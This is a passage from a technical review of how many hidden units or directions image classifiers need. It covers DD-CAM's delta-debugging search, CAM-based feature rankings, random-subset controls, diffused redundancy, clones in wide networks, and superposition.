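DD-CAM masks a feature map by setting it to zero, which is often a more natural replacement than blacking out a pixel. In ResNet-50, Inception v3 and the VGG networks, the last convolutional layer sets negative values to zero, so a filter's output is already zero wherever it does not detect its pattern. A filter whose output is zero across the whole photograph can't belong to a 1-minimal subset, because masking it changes nothing. A 1-minimal subset therefore can't be larger than the number of active filters.

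Zeroing hundreds of active filters at once probably produces a pattern that no ordinary photograph does. If every filter is zero, a linear readout returns only its bias terms, the constants it adds to the class scores, so it always predicts the same class. Images of that class have an empty sufficient subset, but delta debugging would still return at least one feature for them because it assumes that the empty set fails.

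Patch tokens have no comparable resting value, so setting one to zero does not remove it. In a standard vision transformer, each block rescales the tokens before mixing them, which turns a token of zeros into a fixed list of learned numbers that can still affect the other tokens. Leaving the token out, as Jain and colleagues did for missing squares of a photograph, avoids this problem.

### Why one pass is not enough

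In ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception v3, the readout averages each feature map over its positions and computes every class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Khadka and colleagues argue that one test per map is enough here because the contributions add up. The program masks each map in turn, restores it if the top class changes, and never returns to it. This takes 2,048 tests for the 2,048 maps of ResNet-50, while the general procedure could take about 4.2 million. In software engineering, *Avoiding the Familiar to Speed Up Test Case Reduction* (2018) identifies three conditions that can make such a single pass reasonable in practice.

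Even when the feature maps' contributions are additive, the program may not find a 1-minimal subset. Suppose there are only two classes, and three feature maps add +1, +1.5 and −2 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, for a total lead of +0.5. Masking the first map changes the lead to −0.5, so the program keeps that map. Masking the second changes it to −1, so the program keeps that one too. Masking the third raises it to +2.5, so the program drops that map and stops. Either of the two remaining maps would preserve the prediction alone, so the result is not 1-minimal.

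The negative contribution causes the error, as unit D did in the four-unit example. The first two maps are both needed only while the third is present. A second pass fixes this by dropping the first map and keeping the second. The standard algorithm would also find a single map here, because it tests parts on their own. If no contribution were negative, one pass would be enough, since masking a map could never increase the lead.

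With two classes, the program could avoid the problem by testing the maps in order, from the most negative contribution to the most positive, and would find a smallest subset in one pass. This isn't guaranteed for ImageNet, where the predicted class has 999 rivals and a map can help against one but hurt against another. With more than one rival, even a 1-minimal subset may contain a smaller sufficient one, as in this example with two rivals.

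| Maps kept | Lead over first rival | Lead over second rival | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | −4 + 3 + 2 = 1 | yes |
| Q and R | −2 | 5 | no |
| P and R | 5 | −2 | no |
| P and Q | −1 | −1 | no |
| R | 2 | 2 | yes |

Removing any one map changes the prediction, so the set of three is 1-minimal and repeated passes would not reduce it, even though R alone is enough. This can't happen with a single rival and additive contributions, as in the four-unit example.

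For the three networks with linear readouts, the single pass therefore does not achieve the 1-minimality that Khadka and colleagues claim. It is unclear how many surplus maps it leaves in practice. A second pass to remove them should take little compute, because it only has to test the maps that survived the first.

### Good heatmaps, but no count

Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on 2,000 random ImageNet validation images with eight networks: the three with linear readouts, three VGG networks (VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). They masked each image according to its heatmap and ran the network again. The table shows the average drop in confidence, the percentage of images for which confidence rose, and the complexity of the heatmap, which is higher when more of the image is highlighted. The overall score combines the drop, the complexity and the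 similarity between the heatmaps for the full and masked images. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM are older methods.

| Networks | Method | Average drop (%) | Confidence rose (%) | Complexity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | DD-CAM | 13.9 | 46.7 | 0.21 | 0.809 |
| Linear readout | Grad-CAM | 15.3 | 42.0 | 0.25 | 0.801 |
| VGG | DD-CAM | 16.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 | 0.787 |
| VGG | Grad-CAM | 19.1 | 27.9 | 0.26 | 0.744 |
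| Transformers | DD-CAM | 8.3 | 60.0 | 0.20 | 0.799 |
| Transformers | Score-CAM | 15.3 | 22.5 | 0.29 | 0.810 |
| Transformers | Grad-CAM | 78.5 | 9.3 | 0.23 | 0.172 |

DD-CAM had the best overall score on both groups of convolutional networks, though it beat Grad-CAM only slightly where the readout was linear. On transformers it came second to Score-CAM. It took about 47 to 166 times as long as Grad-CAM, depending on the group.

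In a second experiment, Khadka and colleagues compared heatmaps for 1,000 chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. The network was a DenseNet-121, which is also convolutional. The overlap, which is the area shared by the heatmap and the boxes divided by the total area they cover together, was 0.263 for DD-CAM, 0.181 for the next best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. DD-CAM's heatmaps covered 69% of the area inside the boxes, but 69% of the area they highlighted was outside the boxes.

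These scores measure heatmaps, and the main text does not report how many features DD-CAM keeps on average. Complexity doesn't determine that number, because one feature map may highlight half the photograph and a hundred may highlight the same spot. It gives some information about the number of patch tokens, since each belongs to one place in the picture. If the patches outside the subset are blank in the heatmap, a complexity of 0.20 implies the subset contains at least about 39 of the 196 patches on average.

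A 1-minimal set can also be large. Suppose that 100 maps each add 1 to a class's lead and that the bias terms subtract 99.5. Removing any one map then makes the class lose its lead, so the whole layer is 1-minimal. DD-CAM's results show that a reduced set of features can produce good heatmaps, but they don't establish that a few feature maps are enough to classify a photograph.

DD-CAM's label test requires only that the same class comes first, so it may also accept subsets that produce the prediction through a different balance of evidence from the one in the intact network. Zeller found a similar problem when shrinking random text that crashed the Unix program nroff. Two or three characters were enough to cause some crash, but it took more than 50 to crash the program at the same place as the original text.

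### Ranking features by their average contribution

Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, do report shares of features, which they chose by ranking. They start from the weights that a CAM method gives to each feature map. For ImageNet, the importance of feature f to class c is

$$I_{f,c} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{n:\,y_n=c}\ \sum_p w_n^{f,c}\, A_n^f(p),$$

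where A is the feature's value at position p in image n, w is its weight, and the first sum covers the N_c images whose true class is c. For datasets with few classes, the average covers all the images. Li and colleagues kept the features with the highest importance, blocked the rest and measured performance without retraining. They kept the top 5% for six datasets, 20% for MNIST and 25% for ImageNet.

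| Dataset | Share kept (%) | Score with all features (%) | Score with kept features (%) | Score with the other features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 20 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 7.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 5 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 50.7 |
| Arthritis, MRI | 5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 53.2 |
| Lung cancer, CT | 5 | 81.3 | 77.2 | 52.4 |
| Pneumonia, X-ray | 5 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer, ultrasound | 5 | 76.4 | 64.2 | 51.1 |
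| Skin cancer, photographs | 5 | 78.0 | 73.5 | 52.5 |

The features that Li and colleagues kept account for most of the networks' performance, and without them performance falls close to chance on every dataset. But Li and colleagues overstate the result when they say that these features perform as well as the full set. Although they label every score an accuracy, the medical scores match what they elsewhere call AUC, on which random guessing scores 50%. With only the kept features, the medical networks lost between 12% and 46% of their performance above that level.

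The ranking considers each feature separately, so it can keep several that carry the same information. It also measures how much a feature raises one class's score, not how much it increases that class's lead over the others. A filter that raises every class's score equally would therefore rank high without helping to tell the classes apart. A joint search such as delta debugging could find smaller sets because of these limitations.

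It is also unclear whether the shares describe global subsets. The importance values are specific to each class, and the main text doesn't explain how Li and colleagues combined them when measuring accuracy over all classes. If they used the ranking for each image's true class, the mask would carry information about the correct class, and the different classes together could use far more than 25% of the layer.

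### Why the MNIST and ImageNet shares are close

Digits and photographs may need very different numbers of features, even though the shares of 20% and 25% are similar. A quarter of a 512-filter layer is 128 filters, but a fifth of a 50-feature layer is ten. The architectures also differ, since the MNIST network is a small transformer with two attention layers and the ImageNet networks are standard ResNets and VGGs. Li and colleagues concede that what should count as a feature in a transformer still needs to be worked out.

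Accuracy also fell by different amounts, 1.7 points on ImageNet and 6.1 on MNIST, where the error rate rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. Li and colleagues set the shares by hand instead of finding the smallest share that met a common standard. If they had limited the loss on MNIST to 1.7 points, that network might have needed a larger share than the ImageNet one.

A poor ranking of the feature maps could also inflate the share needed for MNIST. Li and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's weights, which average over positions, do not suit MNIST because the digits are usually in the centre. The total activation in its MNIST heatmaps correlated negatively with the class score. If the ranking used those weights, useful feature maps may have ranked low, and the network would have needed a larger share to include them.

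The sparse decision trees of Hada and colleagues gave the opposite order, with 63% of the units for MNIST and 17% for the ImageNet classes. Their ImageNet task had only 16 classes, and the number of classes seems to matter in the feature rankings too. Li and colleagues used the same families of ResNet and VGG for cats and dogs as for ImageNet. In a layer of 512 filters, the 5% for two classes is about 26 filters, and the 25% for a thousand classes is 128.

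## Randomly chosen neurons

The filter rankings and sparse decision trees in earlier sections select units that work well, and they yielded sufficient subsets much smaller than the layer. A small subset suggests a localised code only if most other subsets of the same size fail. If almost any 200 units preserve the classification, finding 200 that do does not show where the network stores its information. The control is to run the same test on random subsets of the same size. The pixels that Carter and colleagues chose easily outperformed random pixels, which left their CIFAR-10 networks at chance accuracy. Chosen hidden units often have a much smaller advantage over random ones.

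### Running the control

The best-ranked units need to be compared with random sets as well as with the worst-ranked units, as Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi found in *NeuroActiSep* (2026). They ranked the hidden units of three language models by how differently each behaved before true and false answers, then trained linear classifiers on the top few thousand to predict false answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers using Mistral's best-ranked units scored 0.825 and those using its worst-ranked units scored 0.507. But 50 random sets of the same size averaged 0.829, and random sets also did slightly better than the best-ranked units in the other two models. On new questions, choosing units by rank helped most when the sets were very small.

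A single random draw can mislead too. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 attention heads in a model that answers questions about pictures. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a transformer. In one test, they forced a set of heads to attend to one part of the picture and measured how far the answer followed. None of the 12 chosen sets clearly beat random sets from the same layers, and single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. In the other test, they stopped the heads from attending to the picture, and two of the chosen sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random sets. The redirecting masks of Hada and colleagues resemble the first test, so they would need a comparison with random masks of the same size.

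Kadir and Sonntag also give a rule for the number of draws. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.004 with 250.

### Diffused redundancy

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about random subsets of neurons. Its hypothesis is that many random subsets of a layer, if large enough, perform about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. This redundancy is called diffused because it hardly matters which neurons are in the subset.

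They tested this on the last hidden layer of networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

1. Freeze the network and run it on the images of another dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Draw f of the layer's n units at random.
3. Train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on those units alone and measure its test accuracy.
4. Repeat for five random draws and for several values of f.

Let T(m) be the probe's accuracy on a subset m, T(all) its accuracy on the full layer, and M_f the collection of all subsets with f units. The diffused redundancy is

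$$DR = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\min\left\{ f : \frac{1}{|M_f|}\sum_{m \in M_f} \frac{T(m)}{T(\text{all})} \ge \delta \right\},$$

which is the share of units that an experimenter can discard at random and still keep a fraction δ of the accuracy on average. Nanda and colleagues estimate the average from their five draws. The accuracy varied little between draws, which supports the "diffused" part of the hypothesis.

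With δ = 0.9, ResNet50 could lose 90% of its 2,048 units for CIFAR-10 and for Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), 50% for CIFAR-100, and 20% for Flowers (102 kinds of flower). The table shows these results, and those for five other networks, as the number of random units needed.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | Pets | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 (30%) | 77 (20%) | 192 (50%) | 192 (50%) |
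| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 115 (30%) | 115 (30%) | 192 (50%) | 192 (50%) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 (20%) | 51 (10%) | 256 (50%) | 256 (50%) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 (10%) | 205 (10%) | 1,024 (50%) | 1,638 (80%) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 (5%) | 102 (5%) | 410 (20%) | 1,024 (50%) |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 (5%) | 205 (5%) | 819 (20%) | 819 (20%) |

These counts are rough. The results include only a few different shares, which suggests that the tested sizes were far apart. If 50% was the next size tested below 80%, ResNet50 might need anywhere from just over 1,024 to 1,638 units for Flowers. Keeping 90% of the accuracy is also a lenient standard, because a probe that drops from 90% to 81% accuracy passes despite making nearly twice as many mistakes.

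### The effect of the task and the effect of width

Each row of the table shows one network on different datasets, so differences within a row come from the task. For ResNet50, the count rises eightfold from CIFAR-10 to Flowers. In the CIFAR-10 column, where only the network changes, the count stays between 102 and 205, although the widest layer has almost 11 times as many units as the narrowest. The share falls from 30% to 5% mainly because the layers get wider.

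This complicates comparing datasets by the share of a layer they need, as with the trees that Hada and colleagues trained for LeNet5 and VGG16. Even if two tasks need the same number of units, their shares can differ simply because the layers have different widths.

The number of neurons needed also depends on the network. CIFAR-100 needs 1,024 in ResNet50 but 410 in WideResNet50-2, whose last hidden layer is equally wide. The two small transformers need only 192. Part of the difference may arise because each network has to keep 90% of its own accuracy, which is easier for a less accurate network.

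Nanda and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 and Flowers need more units because they have more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Pets has 37 classes and needs no more units than CIFAR-10 in any of the six networks. Pets probably needs fewer units than Flowers because ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog but very few flowers. The pre-trained units already separate many breeds, while the information that separates flowers may be weaker and spread over more units. Pre-training the same architecture on images of plants would test this.

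### What makes a layer redundant

This kind of redundancy requires a wide layer. Nanda and colleagues compared the standard ResNet50 to versions trained with a narrower last hidden layer. Redundancy decreased as the layer got narrower, and a version with eight units needed over 90% of the layer to come close to its full accuracy.

Training also has a large effect on redundancy, which was higher in networks trained on adversarial examples and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection than the usual thousand-class version. Dropout had almost no effect at strengths from 10% to 80%, although it silences random units during training and so might be expected to make random subsets work. A penalty on correlations between units also had almost no effect.

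Another method, Matryoshka representation learning, trains the first few units of the layer to classify on their own, then the first few dozen, and so on up to the full layer. Choosing units in that order worked best when very few were kept, but random units from the same layer did about as well once somewhat more were kept. Nanda and colleagues conjecture that diffused redundancy arises naturally when a layer is wide.

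To explain why random units work, the researchers compared them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A random set of k units did worse than the first k components when k was small, but the two performed almost equally once k exceeded about 20% of the layer. A large enough random set therefore captures roughly as much of the useful variation as the same number of dimensions can hold.

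Discarding units harms some classes more than others. Nanda and colleagues measured inequality between class accuracies with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy. It rose as they discarded units, because most of the loss in accuracy was in a few classes. Class accuracies were slightly more unequal in the Matryoshka network than in the others over part of the range. Anyone who shrinks a layer to save computation could therefore see a small drop in average accuracy and miss a large drop for one class.

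The unequal losses might also be a sign of localised information. If a class depends on a few units, a random draw can easily miss them. But a class that is hard to distinguish from its neighbours would also show losses early, however many units carry it. The affected classes should vary between draws if the cause is localised information, but stay the same if it is similarity between classes.

### Clones in wide networks

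A linear probe is a retrained readout, so these results do not show whether the original classifier could use the information in random units. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested this without any retraining in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept a random set of units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and ran the network with its original readout, drawing 500 random sets of each size. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), extends the work.

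Their MNIST network only had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen units kept accuracy on the training images near 100%.

| Task | Units in the layer | Random units needed | Share of the layer | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | 50 | 10% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 20% | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 20% | 14 |

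Accuracy on test images continued to improve beyond these sizes. With w units kept, the error approached its limit according to

$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}},$$

where error_∞ is the error of an ensemble of 20 full networks. Averaging independent measurements follows the same law, since four times as many measurements halve the typical error. Below the sizes in the table, the error fell faster than this, as if each new unit still added something the others lacked.

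Doimo and colleagues call a random set of neurons above the critical size a clone. A clone fits the training images and can also reproduce the whole layer's activations almost perfectly through a linear formula, with small, nearly uncorrelated errors. On this account, a widening layer first learns new features of the data and then makes noisy copies of those it already has. The CIFAR-10 layer holds about five clones. Any random set of the right size can serve as a clone, so clones are not fixed modules.

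A simple calculation shows why an unchanged readout can survive the loss of four-fifths of its inputs. Suppose unit i adds cᵢ to the correct class's lead over a rival, and an experimenter keeps each unit with probability p. Ignoring the readout's constant terms, the average remaining lead divided by its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\,\sqrt{N}, \qquad N = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

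N is the effective number of units that contribute to the lead. It equals 1 if a single unit provides the entire lead, and 50 if 50 units contribute equally. With a fifth of the units kept, the ratio is 0.5 for N = 1 and 3.5 for N = 50. The single unit is kept in only one draw in five, so the lead is usually lost, whereas a lead shared equally by 50 units almost always survives.

The clones are therefore good evidence against a code in which each class depends on a few irreplaceable units, but weaker evidence for a distributed code, in which each unit serves several classes. If ten classes divided a layer of 512 units, each would have about 51 dedicated units. That code would be localised, but random subsets would work as well as in the second case above. Distinguishing a localised code from a distributed one requires measuring what each unit contributes to each class.

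### Low intrinsic dimension

Doimo attributes clones to the low intrinsic dimension of the layer's activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space. Similarly, the layer has 512 activations for each CIFAR-10 image, but they lie close to a surface with only about 12 dimensions.

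The thesis describes a way to estimate this number from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the dimension is d, the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first with probability t^(−d). In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In 12 dimensions, this happens for about one point in 4,000, because the distances to the two neighbours are much more alike.

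Adding units to a layer hardly changes its intrinsic dimension, which seems to depend mainly on the classification task. The new units must therefore repeat information already in the layer. This fits the results of Nanda and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where wider layers needed a smaller share of their units.

The intrinsic dimension is a lower bound on the number of units a clone needs, but the actual number is much higher. One reason is that the surface may be curved. A circle has one dimension, but describing a point on it with linear coordinates takes two. Random units also overlap in what they measure, so a clone needs more of them than it would if they were chosen to complement one another.

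Clone size also depends on the architecture, even for one dataset and an unchanged readout. For a wide DenseNet40 trained on CIFAR-10, Doimo's estimates range from about 170 to 350 units. When he added a final layer of 128 units to the same design, 16 random units from that layer were enough to fit the training images with an error below 0.5%.

### When random subsets fail

Clones appeared only in networks that fitted all their training images and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The same CIFAR-10 architectures trained without weight decay did not develop clones, no matter how wide the layer was.

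Networks that fit their training images equally well can differ in how well they tolerate the random removal of units. Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order while leaving the readout unchanged. Networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorising, lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on correct labels, although both kinds began with almost perfect training accuracy. Among 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best also tolerated more random removal than the five that generalised worst.

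ImageNet was the main exception to the clones account. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet50s with last hidden layers of up to 8,192 units, four times the usual width. Even the widest network misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones, and half of the layer's units were not enough to reproduce the whole layer's activations accurately. The researchers conclude that 8,192 units are too few to store all the relevant ImageNet features redundantly.

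Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the diffused redundancy of a ResNet50 with only 2,048 units. Telling ten or 37 classes apart takes only part of the information in an ImageNet network, and a random subset of units can contain that part without containing all the information. Nanda and colleagues also retrained the readout and accepted 90% of the full accuracy, while a clone has to match the full layer almost exactly with the original readout.

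Retraining more of the network narrows the gap between chosen and random subsets further. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) removed 25%, 50% or 75% of networks' filters and then continued training. Random removal was not much worse than the best methods for choosing filters. After that much retraining, good performance shows that the remaining filters can relearn the task, but reveals little about which filters the original classifier used.

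### Choosing units by mapping entropy

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose a subset of units without using labels or the readout, and compare it with random subsets. They reduce each unit's activation to its sign, so each image produces a pattern of pluses and minuses. They then look for the subset of units that can best be used to reconstruct how often each full pattern occurs.

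Let p(φ) be the frequency of the full pattern φ. Keeping only some units merges the patterns that differ in the others. The method divides the total frequency of each merged group evenly among its members, which gives an estimate p̄(φ). The mapping entropy is the mismatch between the two:

$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_\varphi p(\varphi)\,\log\frac{p(\varphi)}{\bar p(\varphi)}.$$

Suppose two units produce the patterns ++, −+ and −− for 50%, 25% and 25% of the images. Keeping only the first unit merges −+ with −−. These are equally common, so dividing their total evenly recovers the true frequencies and the mapping entropy is 0. Keeping only the second unit merges ++ with −+ and assigns each 37.5% instead of 50% and 25%, so the mapping entropy is about 0.04. The method therefore keeps the first unit.

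The example also shows a limitation of mapping entropy, which is 0 here even though the first unit cannot distinguish −+ from −−. If those two patterns belonged to different classes, the discarded unit would have been essential. An experiment is therefore needed to determine whether the chosen units are useful for classification.

Mele and colleagues ran two such experiments on networks with a single hidden layer of 30 units. One network learned an artificial task with two kinds of signal, and the other learned to tell 1s from 7s in randomly shifted MNIST images. On the artificial task, chosen subsets of 8 or 12 units were clearly more accurate than typical random ones. The advantage was smaller at 15 and 18 units and almost gone at 22. On MNIST, the advantage was clearest between about 3 and 12 units, and with more units the chosen and random subsets had similar accuracy.

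Choosing units rather than drawing them at random can therefore help most when the subset is small, as in the language models. When the subset covers most of the layer, a random subset of the same size contains many of the same units. For example, two random subsets of 22 units from a layer of 30 share about 16 on average.

The artificial task also shows how sensitive a fixed readout can be to the removal of units. Half of the 30 units had weights concentrated on a small part of the input, and the other half had weights that alternated in sign across it. Either half alone could separate the two classes, but the two halves shifted the output by different amounts. With the original readout, accuracy fell to about 50% for every reduced network, because nearly all the outputs landed on the same side of the decision threshold. Mele and colleagues therefore readjusted only the constant term of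 the output before comparing subsets. Without that adjustment, the classifier would have seemed to need nearly all its units, although half of them held enough information to separate the classes.

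## Units or directions: how the choice of basis changes the count

Every count of hidden units so far, whether experimenters chose the units or drew them at random, depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. Writing the same activations in other coordinates can change the count without changing any prediction.

### One unit or four

Suppose a layer has four units with activations z, and a linear readout gives a class the score w · z. For one image z = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the class has weights w = (1, 0, 0, 0), so the first unit supplies the whole score of 1. Now rotate both vectors with an orthogonal matrix that turns any vector (s, a, b, c) into

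$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(s+a+b+c,\ \ s-a+b-c,\ \ s+a-b-c,\ \ s-a-b+c\big).$$

After the change of basis, the activation vector and the weight vector both become (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Each unit now adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the score is still 1. The scores of all other images also stay the same, because applying the same orthogonal matrix to the activations and the weights preserves the weighted sum. But an experimenter who wants to keep 90% of the class score now needs all four units instead of one, since three supply only 75%.

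The count also depends on the criterion and the readout. If the class only had to beat a rival with a constant score of 0.2, one rotated unit would be enough. A retrained readout could recover the full score from one rotated unit by raising its weight from 1/2 to 2, but only while the other three original units are at zero. Otherwise the first rotated unit equals (s + a + b + c)/2, and no weight on it can separate s from a, b and c.

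*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network in which no individual hidden unit matches either of the two inputs. In a different basis, the first hidden dimension equals the first input and the second dimension equals the second input. An experimenter who tested only the individual units would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the inputs separately.

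Small counts are easy to get if we count directions instead of units and can choose the directions freely. One direction is always enough to preserve one class score, because the score depends only on the part of z that lies along w. To preserve every prediction of a linear readout with C classes, we need only the differences between the classes' weight vectors, which span at most C − 1 dimensions. That is at most 9 directions for ten digits and 999 for ImageNet, however the network stores its information. A count of directions is therefore informative only if something other than the readout determines which directions are candidates.

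There is evidence that units are better candidates for features than arbitrary directions are. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to the 256 filters of conv-5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes, and found that larger rotations made the resulting mixtures less interpretable. This agrees with the rotation control on VGG16, where a tree needed all 8,192 mixtures to match the accuracy it had reached with 1,366 units. But both controls compare units only with arbitrary mixtures, so some other set of directions could still be better. Net2Vec found that a weighted combination of filters usually detects a concept at least as well as the best single filter, which supports this possibility.

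### More directions than units

Superposition is the main theoretical reason to look for other directions. It is easy to confuse with rotation because both make units polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a representation as superposition only if the directions for different concepts overlap and a decoder can still recover each concept. The rotated example above is not superposition because its four directions remain perpendicular.

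Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with two units that must store three colours. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), which places them 120 degrees apart. Some mixtures are then ambiguous. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both produce the activations (1/3, 0). If a colour may contain at most two of the three components, salmon is no longer possible and the ambiguity disappears.

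Masking one unit in such a code does not remove one colour. For pure green, masking the second unit leaves (−1/2, 0), which is the code for half green plus half blue, so the readout would receive a different colour rather than a weaker green.

The general model writes the activations of a layer with d units as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where the columns a₁ to a_M of A are directions and zᵢ(x) is the strength of direction i in the input x. At most K of the M strengths are above zero for any input. Usually K is much smaller than d, and d is smaller than M.

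Under this model, a few directions can describe an image, even though each direction spans hundreds of units and each unit contributes to many directions. The code is then distributed over units, in the sense of Hinton and colleagues, and sparse over directions. Preserving the prediction might require most of the units but never more than K directions. Rotating the layer by Q doesn't change the number of directions, because it replaces A with QA and leaves z unchanged.

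The AI company Anthropic distinguishes two meanings of "distributed", which it calls composition and superposition. A network that represents a red circle with one unit for "red" and one for "circle" uses composition. It describes the object by combining properties, but the properties don't share units. A search would find two units for the red circle, each with a clear meaning. In superposition, individual units have no single meaning. A code can use both, but there is a trade-off between them.

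### When the directions are unique and recoverable

A count of directions would mean little if the same activations had many equally good sparse descriptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions there is only one efficient description. They assume that the sparse model holds exactly and that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels, which they express as

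$$\lVert Av\rVert \ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert \quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries,}$$

for some fixed γ above zero. They also assume that the inputs include every combination of K directions, in sufficiently varied strengths. Any other set of directions that describes the activations exactly, and meets the same condition on cancelling, then needs at least K directions for some inputs. If it contains fewer than M directions in total, it needs at least 2K for some inputs. K is therefore a property of the representation, unlike the number of units in the four-unit example.

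The theorem doesn't show that any network fits the model. It also leaves open whether an experimenter could find the directions, since nobody knows M in advance and any search uses a limited set of data. A second theorem addresses this. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which direction i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all but the m most common directions. If a learned set of m directions reconstructs the activations almost as well as possible, it recovers direction i approximately whenever

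$$p_i \ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

for a constant C that depends on neither m nor M. The most common directions come first, and larger sets add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall off as 1/i², it covers a number of directions that grows only as √m, although simulations recovered many more.

This second result requires that, for any two directions, each is fairly often active without the other. If snow appeared only in photographs with skiers, no method could use the activations to tell the two directions apart. Peng and colleagues also consider a common exception, in which a narrow concept always occurs with a broader one, as "Labrador" does with "dog". The directions are then no longer unique, because part of the broad direction can be moved into the narrow one. However, the same concepts are active in each input under all the alternative descriptions, so the number of active directions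 does not change.

The experiments support the theory for two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in a learned set of 4,096 had a close match in every larger set, the largest of which had 131,072. Sets trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The experiments did not include image classifiers, and their data may violate the theory's assumptions in other ways.

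Even when the directions are known, a decoder can identify only a limited number of active ones at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a decoder that compares the activations with every direction, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. In a layer with d units and n suitable directions, it almost always identifies a random set of up to about d/log n active directions. The limit falls to about √d if the decoder must succeed for every possible set. With 2,048 units and 32,000 directions, these limits are roughly 200 and 45, ignoring constant factors.

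The number of units needed also depends on the kind of decoder. Suppose one unit stores two rarely active concepts, the first as positive values and the second as negative values. A decoder that separates positive from negative values can read both almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues report that every linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each. Most of the experiments with retrained readouts in earlier sections used linear ones. Under superposition, a linear readout can miss information that a nonlinear one would find, and it then needs more units.

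### Human tests of units and learned directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people recognise the pattern behind a learned direction more easily than the pattern behind a single unit. Its first version was titled *Local vs distributed representations*, where "local" meant single units and "distributed" meant learned directions.

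They took 80 units from many layers of ResNet50 and found a matching direction for each.

1. Select the 300 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Approximate the layer's activations as sums of ten directions, allowing no negative entries in the directions or their strengths. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation.
3. Choose the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.

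Each participant saw only units or only directions. In each trial, nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction appeared on the right and nine that hardly activated it on the left. The participant then decided which of two further images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Experiment on ResNet50 | Correct with units (%) | Correct with directions (%) |
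|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Left-hand images from similar classes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| Synthetic images added | 74.1 | 80.0 |

The second experiment dealt with a flaw in the first. If all the images on the left show monkeys, a participant can reject a monkey without knowing what the images on the right have in common. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the classes on the two sides as closely as they could. Accuracy for units in the deepest block of layers then fell sharply. The advantage of directions over units was larger than in the first experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant. In all three experiments, the advantage grew with depth.

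These results concern how recognisable the patterns are, not how much the network uses them. In the first version of the study, the researchers also measured importance. They removed each unit or direction from the activations of the 300 images that activated it most strongly, then averaged the drop in the class score. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a unit in every block of layers except the first, and the gap widened with depth. They concluded that the network relies more on the learned directions than on the units.

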